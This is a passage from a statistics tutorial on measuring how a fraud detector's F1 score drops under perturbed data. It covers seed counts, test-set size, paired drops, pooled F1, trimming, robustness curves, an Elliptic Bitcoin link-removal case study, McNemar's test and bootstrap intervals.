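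F1 also depends on the number of false alarms. In the running example, with 80 of 100 frauds caught and 40 false alarms, the random choice of test cases gives F1 a standard error of about 0.031, which is larger than the SD of 0.020 across the three seeds. If all the seeds use the same test set and its error affects every run equally, the total standard error is √(0.020²/3 + 0.031²) = 0.033 with three seeds and 0.031 with thirty, so ten times the training barely reduces it.

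Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured this limit in simulated regression problems. They asked how much larger a single test set would have to be to reduce evaluation noise as much as 20 runs do. Twenty training runs on one fixed split matched a test set 1.0 to 2.3 times the original size, depending on the model, with 1.0 for ridge regression, whose training has no randomness. Twenty runs with a fresh split each time matched a test set 3.8 to 9.3 times the original size.

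Extra training seeds therefore cannot make up for having too few frauds in a fixed test set. They are enough only if the question concerns those exact test cases. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, formally distinguish the difference between two methods on one particular test set from their difference on new cases from the same source. The spread between runs contains all the uncertainty about the first, but it can leave out an error in the second that no number of runs reduces. A bank wants to know about frauds it has not yet seen, so the error from using a particular test set also matters.

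The simplest remedy for the European card data is to skip the subsampling. A test set of 20% of the full data contains about 98 frauds, which lowers the standard error of a recall of 0.7 from 0.145 to 0.046.

### Repeated splits of one data set

Fresh splits use more of the frauds, but they all come from the same data set. With 60% of cases for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, two random splits share on average 60% of their training cases and 20% of their test cases. Their F1 scores are therefore correlated, and ten splits provide less information than ten separate data sets would.

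Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, pointed out that most of the usual tests ignore the variation caused by the choice of training set, and proposed corrections. Suppose the scores from any two splits have a correlation of ρ and each score has a variance of σ². The mean of *J* splits then has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The tester cannot observe σ² directly. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so the squared SD across splits estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the variance of the mean by this gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). The correction assumes that ρ equals the number of test cases divided by the number of training and test cases together, which turns the last term into a simple ratio:

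corrected standard error = SD × √(1/J + test cases / training cases)

For ten 60/20/20 splits, the corrected standard error is √(0.1 + 0.333) = 0.658 times the SD, compared with 0.316 times without the correction, so it roughly doubles. With an SD of 0.03, the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 0.021 to 0.045. Using 100 splits instead of ten lowers the corrected standard error only from 0.020 to 0.018.

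The correction can change a conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example in which two models differ by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, with an SD of 0.040 and nine training cases for every test case. The correction raises the standard error from 0.0057 to 0.0145, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance from 0.00006 to 0.09.

The assumed correlation is only an approximation. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive when it holds and show that the corrected variance can otherwise be too high or too low. Their results cover scores that average over cases or pairs of cases, such as ROC-AUC. F1 is a ratio of counts, so the results suggest the same for F1 but don't prove it. With a 20% test share, the formula implies that most of the benefit of extra splits comes from the first five, but Eve and colleagues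 found in their experiments that estimates kept getting more precise beyond that, in some cases up to 20 splits or more.

O'Connell and Speiser also show that random splits lose some precision by testing some cases more often than others. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by dividing the data into *K* parts and testing on each part once, after training on the rest. With five parts, a tester could test on all 492 frauds in the European card data, add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all five, and calculate one F1. The standard error of a recall of 0.7 would be about 0.021, ignoring the extra variation from retraining.

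No method of splitting a data set removes the error that comes from using that data set rather than another. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction to 100 splits of each of four software-project data sets, and notes that the correction does not turn a fixed data set into a sample of organisations. Similarly, repeated splits of one bank's payments cannot show how F1 varies between banks.

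### Choosing the number of seeds

The number of seeds should follow from the smallest drop that would matter in practice, for example one that would make a bank choose another detector. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure the spread of a paired difference. Here, that difference is the drop within each seed. If *s* is the SD of the drops and Δ is the smallest drop that matters, the standard approximation is

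n = 7.85 × (s / Δ)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of Δ with a test at the 5% level. The factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an *s* of 0.03, the results are:

| Smallest drop that matters | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3, raised to 5 |
| 0.02 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 71 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many seeds. The minimum of five seeds comes from Knopov and Shvai, who found a related formula unreliable with fewer.

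A pilot's estimate of *s* can be far off. In one of Knopov and Shvai's cases, the estimate came from only two runs for each of two methods. The formula gave 12 runs per method, but the uncertainty in the estimate meant a range of 4 to 3,542. They found that using an upper confidence bound for the pilot variance made the main test much less likely to be too small. If ten pilot seeds give an *s* of 0.030, an 80% upper bound is 0.039, which raises the number of seeds needed from the 18 in the table to 30.

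Showing that a perturbation causes no meaningful drop needs a separate calculation, because failing to detect a drop may only mean there were too few seeds. In the same case, Knopov and Shvai wanted to show that the two methods differed by less than 0.01 in ROC-AUC. With two runs per method, they had about a 3% chance of showing this, even if the methods were equally good.

The calculation covers only the sources of randomness that the seeds change. If the test set is fixed and holds ten frauds, running 71 training seeds will give a very precise estimate of the mean drop on those ten frauds but leave the drop on other frauds uncertain. The tester should therefore check the number of frauds before running more seeds.

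The tester should write down the list of seeds before the first run and report every one of them, including runs in which training failed. With only a few seeds, it is easy to choose ones that give a convenient result. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), which compares two ways of resampling training data, reports results from three seeds and from 100. In one comparison, the three seeds gave differences of 0.0094, −0.0110 and 0.0250, an average of 0.0078. Over 100 seeds, the average was negative, at −0.0035.

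Deliberately selecting seeds distorts the results more. If F1 has an SD of 0.03 across seeds, keeping the best three of ten raises the mean by about 0.032 on average. A tester who did this only for the perturbed runs could completely hide a real drop of 0.03. Adding seeds one at a time and stopping once the result looks good has a similar effect, even if the report includes every seed that was run.

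## How should means, standard deviations and drops from the baseline be reported?

The tester should calculate the drop separately for each seed, by subtracting that seed's perturbed F1 from its baseline F1. A seed that happens to produce a good detector usually raises both scores, so the subtraction removes most of the seed's effect.

### The matched baseline

A matched baseline has the same seed, data split, threshold rule and test cases as the perturbed run, so only the perturbation differs. This is easy with a frozen detector, because one trained model scores both the clean and perturbed test sets. A retrained detector needs two training runs with the same seed and data split.

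In *Noise Injection* (Mai and Hall, 2025), for example, the test cases differ. Mai and Hall trained a model to tell pneumonia from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, then tested it on 97 images from the same sources as the training data and 849 from other hospitals. Over 31 seeds, mean F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.773, a drop of 0.032. But pneumonia, the positive class, made up 61% of the first test set and 73% of the second, and a higher prevalence raises F1. If the prevalence had been 61% in both sets, the published error rates would give an F1 of about 0.754 for the other hospitals, a drop of about 0.05.

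The same study shows why drops should be reported with their sign. Mai and Hall list absolute F1 gaps between the familiar sources and the other hospitals of 0.032 for the model trained without artificial noise and 0.035 for the model trained with it. These gaps look similar, but F1 fell for the first model and rose for the second, from 0.807 to 0.842. Calculated as baseline minus perturbed F1, the drops are 0.032 and −0.035.

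### Five seeds worked in full

Suppose a test set has 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and the perturbation blanks 10% of the entries. The tester trains a detector with five different seeds on one fixed split, freezes each trained version, and randomly picks a new set of entries to blank for each seed.

| Seed | Clean F1 | Perturbed F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
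| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **Mean** | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.040 |
| **SD** | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.007 |

One SD either side of the mean covers 0.668 to 0.732 for the clean scores and 0.626 to 0.694 for the perturbed ones. The SD describes how much single runs vary, so these ranges would overlap about as much after a thousand runs, and the overlap doesn't show that the drop is due to chance.

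An interval for the drop is a better guide, but only if it accounts for the pairing of the scores. Treating the ten scores as unrelated runs gives a standard error of √(0.032²/5 + 0.034²/5) = 0.021. With a *t* of 2.31, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.008 to 0.088, which includes zero.

The paired calculation uses only the last column. The standard error is 0.007/√5 = 0.0032, and with a *t* of 2.78 the interval is 0.031 to 0.049. F1 fell by between 0.03 and 0.05 on every seed, so a true drop of zero is very unlikely.

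The two intervals differ because of how variances combine. For a clean score *C* and a perturbed score *P*,

variance(C − P) = variance(C) + variance(P) − 2 × covariance(C, P)

The covariance measures how far the two scores move together. To calculate it, multiply each seed's distance from the clean mean by its distance from the perturbed mean, add up the products and divide by *n* − 1. Here the products add up to 0.0042, so the covariance is 0.00105, and the variance of the drop is

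0.00100 + 0.00115 − 2 × 0.00105 = 0.00005

The square root of the paired variance is the SD of 0.007 in the table. The unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance and gives a variance of 0.00215, which is 43 times the paired variance. Without pairing, the tester would need 215 clean and 215 perturbed runs to reach the standard error that five pairs give here.

Real clean and perturbed scores are less closely related than these invented ones. Zhao and Welsch calculated the drop in ROC-AUC within each of their 1,000 splits. On the heart disease data with half the entries missing, their model scored 0.880 ± 0.025 on clean data and 0.835 ± 0.031 on perturbed data, with a paired drop of 0.045 ± 0.018. If the two sets of scores had the same SDs but were uncorrelated, the drop would have an SD of 0.040, so pairing cut its variance to about a fifth.

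The published SDs imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the clean and perturbed scores. For logistic regression, whose score fell by 0.102, the correlation was about 0.7, so pairing may help less when the drop is large.

Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing runs by seed when comparing two algorithms. However, their appendix gives the SD of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two SDs, which would be 0.066 in the five-seed example. The SD is that large only when the two scores move in exactly opposite directions. For uncorrelated scores, it is the square root of the sum of the squared SDs, or 0.046.

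All five runs here share one test set, so even the paired interval leaves out the uncertainty about other frauds.

### Absolute and relative drops

The drop of 0.040 is also 5.7% of the baseline. Absolute and relative drops can rank the same results in opposite orders. If a detector's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.70 on card payments and from 0.40 to 0.32 on bank transfers, the absolute drop is larger for cards (0.10 against 0.08), but the relative drop is larger for transfers (20% against 12.5%).

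Both the absolute and the relative drop depend on prevalence. In the earlier example of noise on every record, lowering the prevalence from 1% to 0.1% reduced the absolute drop from 0.127 to 0.113 but raised the relative drop from 17% to 41%.

A relative drop is also unstable when the baseline is low. A fall in F1 from 0.10 to 0.05 is a 50% loss, even if it comes from only a few frauds. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* left out a detector with a clean F1 of 0.20 because a loss from such a low baseline has little meaning. Attacks made up 12.14% of that study's data, so flagging everything would have scored 0.217, which is higher than the detector's score.

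It is therefore best to report the absolute drop beside the baseline, so that readers can work out the percentage. A report that gives percentages should state whether they are the mean of each seed's percentage drop or the mean drop divided by the mean baseline. Both methods give 5.7% in the five-seed example, but one seed with a low baseline F1 score can make the two results differ widely.

### Mean F1 and pooled F1

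The tester can combine F1 across several test sets either by averaging the F1 scores or by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives and calculating one F1 from the totals.

Suppose two parts, or folds, of a cross-validation contain ten frauds each. In the first, the detector catches eight frauds and raises two false alarms, for an F1 of 16/20 = 0.80. In the second, it catches eight and raises 22 false alarms, for an F1 of 16/40 = 0.40. The mean F1 is 0.60, but pooling the counts gives 16 true positives, 24 false positives and 4 false negatives, for an F1 of 32/60 = 0.533.

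F1 is 2TP / (frauds + flags), so pooling is the same as averaging the scores with frauds plus flags as the weight:

(20 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.40) / 60 = 0.533

Pooled F1 gives more weight to folds with more flags, so it can differ from the mean F1 across folds. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found differences in both directions when they classified news texts with about 1% positives. In one four-fold test, the mean F1 was 69% and the pooled F1 was 58%, because most of the false alarms fell in two folds. In another, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, which lowered the mean to 67%, while the pooled F1 was 77%.

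A simulation compared the two methods by running ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 was 80%. The F1 pooled across folds had almost no bias. The mean of the folds' F1 scores was too low, especially when positives were rare, because missing one more positive in a small fold lowers F1 more than catching one more raises it.

Those results are about folds, which together test each case once. But each seed produces a complete detector, and a bank would install only one of them. Pooling over seeds would count the same frauds several times and leave no spread to report. Testers who use cross-validation should pool the counts from all folds within a seed, calculate one F1 for that seed, and then average the F1 scores over seeds.

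For ranking metrics such as ROC-AUC, Forman and Scholz instead recommend calculating the metric in each fold and averaging the results, because detectors trained on different folds may put their scores on different scales. In one of their tests, the average ROC-AUC was 92%, but merging the scores from all folds into one ranking gave 80%.

### Runs with a zero or undefined F1

A detector that flags nothing has an undefined precision (0/0), but its F1 is still 0 as long as the test set contains at least one fraud. The tester should record the 0 and keep the run. Some software skips such cases, and in Forman and Scholz's second example, skipping such a fold would have raised the mean F1 from 67% to 89%.

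If a test fold contains no frauds, F1 is 0 when the detector raises any false alarms and undefined when it raises none, so it doesn't measure how well the detector catches fraud. Stratified splitting, which gives every fold the same share of fraud, prevents this as long as there are at least as many frauds as folds.

Suppose the fifth detector in the worked example had flagged nothing when 10% of the entries were missing. The mean perturbed F1 would be 0.532 and the mean drop 0.168. Leaving out that seed would bring the mean drop back to 0.040 and hide that one detector in five had stopped working. The report should give the mean with the failed run included, and the number of runs that failed.

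### What a trimmed mean discards

Heidrich and colleagues removed the highest and lowest of their ten F1 scores before averaging, to limit the influence of outliers, but in a robustness test an outlier may be the most important result.

When the fifth run fails, trimming removes the clean scores 0.74 and 0.66 and the perturbed scores 0.71 and 0. The trimmed means are 0.700 for the clean scores and 0.650 for the perturbed ones, so the drop appears to be 0.050 instead of 0.168.

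Trimming the clean and perturbed scores separately also breaks their pairing by seed. In this example, seed 3 counts only towards the perturbed mean and seed 5 only towards the clean mean. Heidrich and colleagues also trimmed the baseline and comparison scores separately, so the differences they report may compare means from different seeds. Calculating the drops before trimming keeps the pairs together, but it still discards the failure and gives a mean drop of 0.043.

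Plotting the score from every run shows low scores that a mean or a best run could hide. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational-Wave Glitches* (2026), which classifies disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors, plots the distribution of weighted F1 over repeated runs. Some models had long tails of low scores. With five or ten seeds, a plot can show each score as a dot.

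### Summaries over levels and types

The area under the robustness curve combines the F1 scores at several perturbation levels into one number. The tester joins the scores with straight lines, measures the area below them and divides it by the width of the range of levels. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) uses a similar area for detection rates, with unevenly spaced contamination levels from 0 to 50%.

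Suppose the five detectors in the worked example score 0.55, 0.62, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.51 with 30% of the entries missing, a mean of 0.550. With 60% missing, none of them flags anything. The area from 0 to 30% is

(10 × (0.700 + 0.660)/2 + 20 × (0.660 + 0.550)/2) / 30 = 0.630

Extending the range to 60% lowers the area to 0.453, although the detectors are the same. An area is therefore meaningful only when its range is stated. A plain average over the tested levels is even more arbitrary, because adding a few very mild levels raises it. Adding those levels barely changes the area if it is calculated with straight lines between the levels.

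The area under an F1 curve can also hide a sudden failure. At levels of 0, 10%, 20% and 30% missing values, F1 scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 give an area of 0.55, but scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.10 give the same area. An operator who expects 30% missing values would get an F1 of 0.40 from the first detector and 0.10 from the second, so the full curve has to appear beside any summary.

Averaging over perturbation types requires deciding how much weight to give each type. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) criticises the lack of standard robustness measures for tabular data and proposes a tool that calculates a single score across several attack methods. A single score is convenient, but it depends on which methods are included. In the first results grid, Detector A's F1 score fell by 0.127 with 30% missing values and by 0.022 under the stronger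 noise, an average drop of 0.075. Adding a third perturbation type with a drop of 0.001 would lower the average to 0.050, but the detector would be no more robust and its largest drop would still be 0.127.

An average may also be far from every result it summarizes. At the highest noise level in the tests by Bouke and colleagues, the detection rates on their four data sets were 0.360, 0.312, 0.742 and 0.790. The average is 0.551, but the model still caught most attacks on two data sets and missed most on the other two.

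The worst-case drop is biased upward, because the type with the largest measured drop tends to be one whose runs scored low by chance. If ten types all have a true drop of 0.04 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01, the largest of the ten estimates will be about 0.055 on average. A tester can reduce this bias by finding the worst type with one set of seeds and measuring its drop again with new ones.

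### Why a standard deviation can shrink as the detector fails

When F1 is near its floor, a small SD means only that the detectors have failed in the same way. In the worked example, the SD of F1 is 0.032 on clean data, 0.034 with 10% of the entries missing and 0.048 with 30% missing. It falls to 0 with 60% missing, because all five detectors flag nothing and score 0. If the tester had re-tuned the thresholds on data with no information left, all five would have flagged everything and scored 0.020, again with an SD of 0.

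The SD may rise at first, when some runs fail before others. The SD for Heidrich and colleagues' support vector classifier rose sharply after half the links were removed, perhaps because the classifier had failed in some runs but not yet in others.

When every perturbed score is 0, the SD of those scores is also 0, but each seed's drop equals its baseline score, so the drops have the baseline's SD of 0.032. The seed whose detector scores highest on clean data therefore also has the largest drop.

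Even when scores are far from the floor, a small SD does not by itself mean that a model performs well. In *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026), decision trees had the smallest SD of macro F1 across seeds on a diabetes data set, about 0.012. But their mean was only about 0.652, compared with 0.671 for logistic regression, whose SD was 0.022.

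### A model table

The table below reports the worked example in full. The values after ± are SDs over the five seeds.

| Missing entries | Precision | Recall | F1 | Lowest F1 | Drop in F1 | 95% interval for mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 ± 0.032 | 0.700 ± 0.032 | 0.700 ± 0.032 | 0.66 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.743 ± 0.038 | 0.594 ± 0.031 | 0.660 ± 0.034 | 0.62 | 0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
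| 30% | 0.733 ± 0.065 | 0.440 ± 0.039 | 0.550 ± 0.048 | 0.50 | 0.150 ± 0.019 | 0.127 to 0.173 |
| 60% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 ± 0.032 | 0.661 to 0.739 |

The precision and recall columns show a change that is barely visible in F1. With 10% of the entries missing, F1 falls by only 0.040, but the average number of missed frauds rises from 300 to 406 while false alarms fall from 300 to 206. The detector is flagging fewer cases, so a lower threshold might recover some of the loss.

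Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) report precision and recall alongside F1 in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, which tests a model that labels medical articles by type of study. When they replaced medical terms in the articles and scrambled some of the wording, F1 fell by 0.095, precision by 0.028 and recall by 0.145.

They also calculated that the model lost 25.4% of its correct labels. With a clean recall of 0.658, that loss alone would have lowered recall by 0.167. The model must therefore have found some labels that it had missed before, which added about 0.022 to recall. A fraud report can likewise count newly missed and newly caught frauds separately.

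The table needs the following information with it:

- **Seeds:** their number and what they vary. Here, five seeds vary the training and the missing entries, on one fixed split.
- **The meaning of ±:** for the perturbed F1 of 0.660, the SD is 0.034, the standard error 0.015 and the half-width of the 95% interval 0.042. A bare "±" could be any of these.
- **Test set:** the number of frauds and the total number of cases, here 1,000 and 100,000.
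- **Threshold rule:** here, the tester chose each threshold on clean validation data and kept it for all levels.
- **F1 version:** here, F1 with fraud as the positive class.
- **Level:** its unit and what the percentage refers to. In the industrial control study, a 10% level meant adding attack records equal to 10% of the clean training set, so they made up 9.1% of the final set.
- **Per-seed values:** a file with one row for each seed, type and level, including failed runs. Each row should list the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. For seed 1 with 10% of the entries missing, these are 594, 206, 406 and 98,794. From such a file, readers can recalculate the paired drops, try another summary or convert F1 to a different prevalence.

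## When is one detector more robust than another?

Suppose we test two new detectors, A and B, on the same cases. With 20% of the entries missing, A's F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and B's from 0.70 to 0.66. B loses much less, but A still has the higher F1. Which detector is more robust depends on the definition, and there are at least three possible definitions.

Whether detector A or detector B is more robust depends on the definition. A has the higher F1 on perturbed data (0.75, compared with 0.66 for B), but B's F1 drops less under perturbation (by 0.04, compared with 0.15 for A).

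In the third meaning, a detector is more robust if its F1 drops less than its clean score predicts. To measure this, the tester plots perturbed F1 against clean F1 for a group of reference detectors, fits a straight line, and checks how far above or below the line each detector lies. If the line predicts a perturbed F1 of 0.10 + 0.70 × clean F1, A is 0.02 above its prediction of 0.73 and B is 0.07 above its prediction of 0.59.

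These meanings differ only in how much credit they give for the clean score. If the line has a slope of *b*, A's lead over B is

(0.75 − 0.66) − b × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.09 − 0.20b

A slope of 0 gives the first meaning, with A ahead by 0.09, and a slope of 1 gives the second, with B ahead by 0.11. B is ahead whenever the slope is greater than 0.45, so under the third meaning the choice of reference detectors can change which detector counts as more robust.

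The smaller drop in F1 is the easiest of the three to misread, because a detector with constant output loses nothing. For example, if 1% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that flags every payment has an F1 of 0.020 however the data is perturbed. No detector can lose more F1 than it started with, so comparing drops favours weak detectors. Drops are most informative when the detectors have similar baseline F1 scores.

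An operator choosing a detector needs to compare F1 scores at the perturbation level they expect. The drop in F1 is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much harm a fault does, for example when deciding whether to repair a data feed or stop relying on it.

### The difference in drops

To compare how much two detectors lose, the quantity to estimate is the difference in drops, calculated within each seed:

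difference in drops = (clean A − perturbed A) − (clean B − perturbed B)

Here are five invented seeds for the example:

| Seed | A clean | A perturbed | B clean | B perturbed | A's drop | B's drop | Difference in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
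| 4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| **Mean** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The differences have an SD of 0.007, which gives a 95% interval of 0.101 to 0.119. Under each seed, both detectors need the same data split, test cases and missing entries. They don't need the same starting weights, and couldn't share them if one were a neural network and the other a set of decision trees.

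In the same table, A leads in perturbed F1 by 0.09, with an interval of 0.075 to 0.105. Both intervals are far from zero, so running more seeds would not settle which detector is more robust. The tester has to say which meaning of "more robust" they are using.

Comparing two detectors' robustness requires testing the difference between their F1 drops, not just testing each drop separately. For example, one detector's F1 might drop by 0.04, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.07, and another's by 0.03, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.07. Only the first drop is distinguishable from zero, but the two differ by just 0.01, and these results don't suggest that the second detector is more robust.

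### Curves that cross

Now suppose that when 40% of the entries are missing, A's F1 falls to 0.50 and B's to 0.60. A has the higher F1 at 0% and 20%, but B has the higher F1 at 40%. If F1 changed linearly between 20% and 40%, the curves would cross at about 29%, but the real curves could cross anywhere in that range. In the first sense, neither detector is more robust at every level.

The choice then depends on how often each level occurs. If 40% of the entries are missing in a share *q* of weeks and the data are complete in the other weeks, A's average weekly F1 is 0.90 − 0.40*q* and B's is 0.70 − 0.10*q*. B has the higher average only if outages affect more than two thirds of weeks. But a bank that needs an F1 of at least 0.55 even during an outage would have to choose B.

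### Removing links from a Bitcoin network

The study by Heidrich and colleagues shows how much the answer can vary on real fraud data. The researchers used the Elliptic network, which has 203,769 Bitcoin transactions joined by 234,355 links representing flows of money. They calculated 24 graph signals, features that describe a transaction's place in the network, and sorted them into seven groups. They added each group in turn to the ordinary transaction features and trained six kinds of classifier.

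The table shows the mean F1 at each level of link removal. Each value is the average of five classifiers' trimmed means over ten seeds. The averages leave out the sixth classifier, naive Bayes, which scored only 0.291 without graph signals.

| Graph signals added | All links | 25% removed | 50% removed | Drop at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Centrality (importance in the network) | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
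| Cohesion (how tightly neighbours are linked) | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.006 |
| Community (membership of a cluster) | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.018 |
| Proximity (closeness to other transactions) | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.809 | 0.087 |
| Spectral (large-scale patterns of links) | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.809 | 0.034 |
| Structural role (such as hub or bridge) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.008 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.888 | 0.033 |

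As links were removed, the gain from proximity signals fell fastest, from 0.062 with all links to 0.036 and then to −0.025 with half the links gone, at which point the signals lowered performance on average. The gain from graph neural networks also shrank but stayed positive, at 0.088, 0.064 and 0.054.

The three meanings of "robust" favour different signals. With half the links removed, graph neural networks have the highest F1, but cohesion signals have the smallest drop of the seven groups. The classifiers without graph signals lose no F1, because they never use the links. Graph neural networks and cohesion signals both score about 0.018 above the F1 predicted by a line fitted to the seven groups, while proximity signals score 0.047 below it.

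The proximity and community curves also cross. Proximity's F1 score is 0.014 higher than community's with all links and 0.055 lower with half of them. With 25% of the links, the scores differ by only 0.002.

Averaging over classifiers hides where the losses occur. This table compares the drops for proximity and graph neural networks with half the links removed:

| Classifier | Drop, proximity | Drop, graph neural networks | Difference in drops |
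|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression | 0.017 | 0.040 | −0.023 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.316 | 0.050 | 0.266 |
| Random forest | 0.009 | 0.025 | −0.016 |
| XGBoost | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The average difference of 0.053 comes entirely from the support vector classifier. Without that classifier, both groups of signals lose 0.030. The crossing with community signals remains, but the gap when half the links are removed shrinks from 0.055 to 0.008.

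The gain from graph neural networks is also uneven, though positive on average. With half the links removed, XGBoost scored 0.916 and the random forest 0.892 with the networks' signals, compared with 0.920 and 0.905 without any graph signals. The XGBoost difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Heidrich and colleagues suggest that operators with incomplete networks may get more stable results from coarser or role-based signals than from proximity signals. This advice fits the support vector classifier, but XGBoost with proximity signals still had an F1 score of 0.928 with half the links removed, tied for the highest of any combination at that level. Signals therefore have to be compared with reference to a specific classifier.

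### What the link-removal test measures

Heidrich and colleagues seem to have refitted the classifiers at each level, though they do not say so explicitly. They repeated the same protocol with the recalculated signals. Proximity signals are coordinates whose axes are arbitrary and change with each recalculation, so a classifier fitted to the old coordinates would probably have lost far more than the 0.023 that XGBoost lost.

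A detector that is not refitted might therefore lose much more F1 after a sudden data fault. The refitted classifiers still used the settings that the researchers had tuned on the full network. Some of the support vector classifier's loss may come from settings that no longer suited its inputs, and re-tuning might recover it.

The study seems to use only one random draw of removed links at each level, so another draw could change the close results, such as the 0.002 gap at 25%.

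The data cover 49 successive time steps, but the splits are random, so the classifiers could learn from transactions later than the ones they were tested on. The signals also came from a network that included the test transactions. The researchers chose this design because it keeps changes in fraud over time from affecting the comparison between signals, but the F1 scores are probably higher than a detector would reach on future transactions.

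### Why McNemar's test does not compare F1

Heidrich and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether graph signals improved a classifier. The test counts only the cases that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which two methods are both right on seven and both wrong on four. The new method alone is right on eight and the old one alone on one, so accuracy rises by (8 − 1)/20 = 0.35.

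If the two methods were equally prone to error, each of the nine disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split of 8 to 1 or wider, in either direction, would have a probability of 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 0.039.

For larger counts, let *b* be the number of cases only the first detector gets right and *c* the number only the second gets right. The usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Dietterich (1998) explains in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that the hypothesis being tested is that the two detectors have the same error rate. Two detectors can have the same F1 but different error rates, or the same error rate but different F1 scores.

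For example, suppose one detector catches 60 of 100 frauds with 40 false alarms. A second flags the same payments and 50 more, of which 15 are frauds and 35 are genuine. Both have an F1 of 0.600, but the first makes 80 errors and the second 100. McNemar's statistic is (|35 − 15| − 1)² / 50 = 7.22, so the difference in errors is significant (p = 0.007) even though the F1 scores are equal.

A detector that catches 80 of 100 frauds with 40 false alarms makes 60 errors, and so does one that catches 50 with 10 false alarms. The test therefore shows no difference between them, although their F1 scores are 0.727 and 0.625.

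Flagging more payments can raise both F1 and the error rate. Flagging one more payment reduces the expected number of errors only if the payment is more likely than not to be fraud, but it raises F1 if that probability is more than half the current F1. For example, at an F1 of 0.600, flagging a payment with a 40% chance of being fraud improves F1 and worsens the error rate.

The naive Bayes results show this. F1 was 0.291 without graph signals and 0.292 with either proximity or spectral signals. Yet by McNemar's test, the classifier was significantly worse with proximity signals on nine of the ten seeds and significantly better with spectral signals on all ten.

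Dietterich also warns that the test does not measure variation from training, because it compares two detectors trained on one training set. Repeating it for each seed, as Heidrich and colleagues did, shows whether the result is consistent, but the ten tests are not independent because their splits overlap. The test also cannot compare two drops, because they involve four sets of decisions.

### Bootstrap and permutation tests on F1

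An error rate is an average over cases, which makes its variation easy to calculate. Keller, Bengio and Wong (2005), in *Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests*, point out that a difference in F1 cannot be split up this way, because the denominator also changes with the cases. They use a paired bootstrap instead, which imitates new test sets by resampling the existing one. It extends easily to the difference in drops:

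1. From a test set of 10,000 cases, draw 10,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each case drawn, keep all four decisions: A's and B's, on clean and on perturbed data.
3. Calculate the four F1 scores and the difference in drops.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the range excludes zero, the two trained detectors' F1 scores would probably also drop by different amounts on other cases from the same source. To include variation from training, the tester can also draw the seeds with replacement, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. If many frauds come from the same card, the tester should draw cards with all their payments instead of drawing single payments.

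Resampling the cases with both detectors' decisions kept together gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference in F1 between the two detectors with an F1 of 0.600. Resampling the cases separately for each detector would give about 0.055, because it does not account for the fact that they mostly flag the same payments.

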